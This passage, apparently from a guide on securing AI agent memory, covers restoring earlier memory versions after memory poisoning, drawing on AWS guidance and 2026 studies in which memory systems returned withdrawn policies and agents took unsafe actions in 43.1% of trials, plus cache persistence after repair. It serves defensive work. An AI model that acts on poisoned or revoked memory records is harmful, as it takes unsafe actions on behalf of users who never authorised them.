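### Keeping earlier versions without using them

A system can restore an earlier version of its memory only if it has kept one. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends a history that the software can add to but not rewrite, so that investigators can replay events after a suspected attack. It also recommends regular exercises that simulate memory poisoning. Amazon's memory service marks outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them, according to AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, which also suggests signing sensitive records and checking the signature on every read.

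A record marked invalid can still do harm if the recall step does not check the mark. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded memory systems with a withdrawn policy and its replacement, then asked ordinary questions. Graphiti in its default configuration, and Mem0 with its usual filter turned off, returned the withdrawn policy every time and ranked it above the current one. Agents built on nine different models then took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.

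Telling the models to disregard outdated facts lowered this only to 37.2%, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which policy was outdated. Filtering out withdrawn records before the model read them reduced it to 0 of 1,620, with a Wilson interval upper limit of about 0.24%.

A permission level doesn't solve this problem, because the withdrawn policy came from a legitimate source. If the landlord really changes banks, the old account number still has the user's full authority. The recall filter therefore has to check whether a claim is current as well as who supplied it. The repair tool should also mark the old claim as withdrawn itself. When Shen and colleagues gave five memory systems only plain text stating that a policy had changed, Graphiti recorded the withdrawal in 4 of 9 scenarios, Zep in 6, and the other three in none.

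If an agent is running during the repair, its cache may need repair too. Software often caches the model's intermediate calculations on text it has already read, to avoid repeating them. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) shows that restoring the stored memory doesn't necessarily restore this cache, so text that the memory no longer contains can still influence the model. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) describes a repair that cuts the cache back to the point before the bad text and reprocesses only what came after, using up to nine times fewer tokens than a full reset. For a household's finance agent, it is simpler to end the session, clear the cache and start again from the repaired memory.
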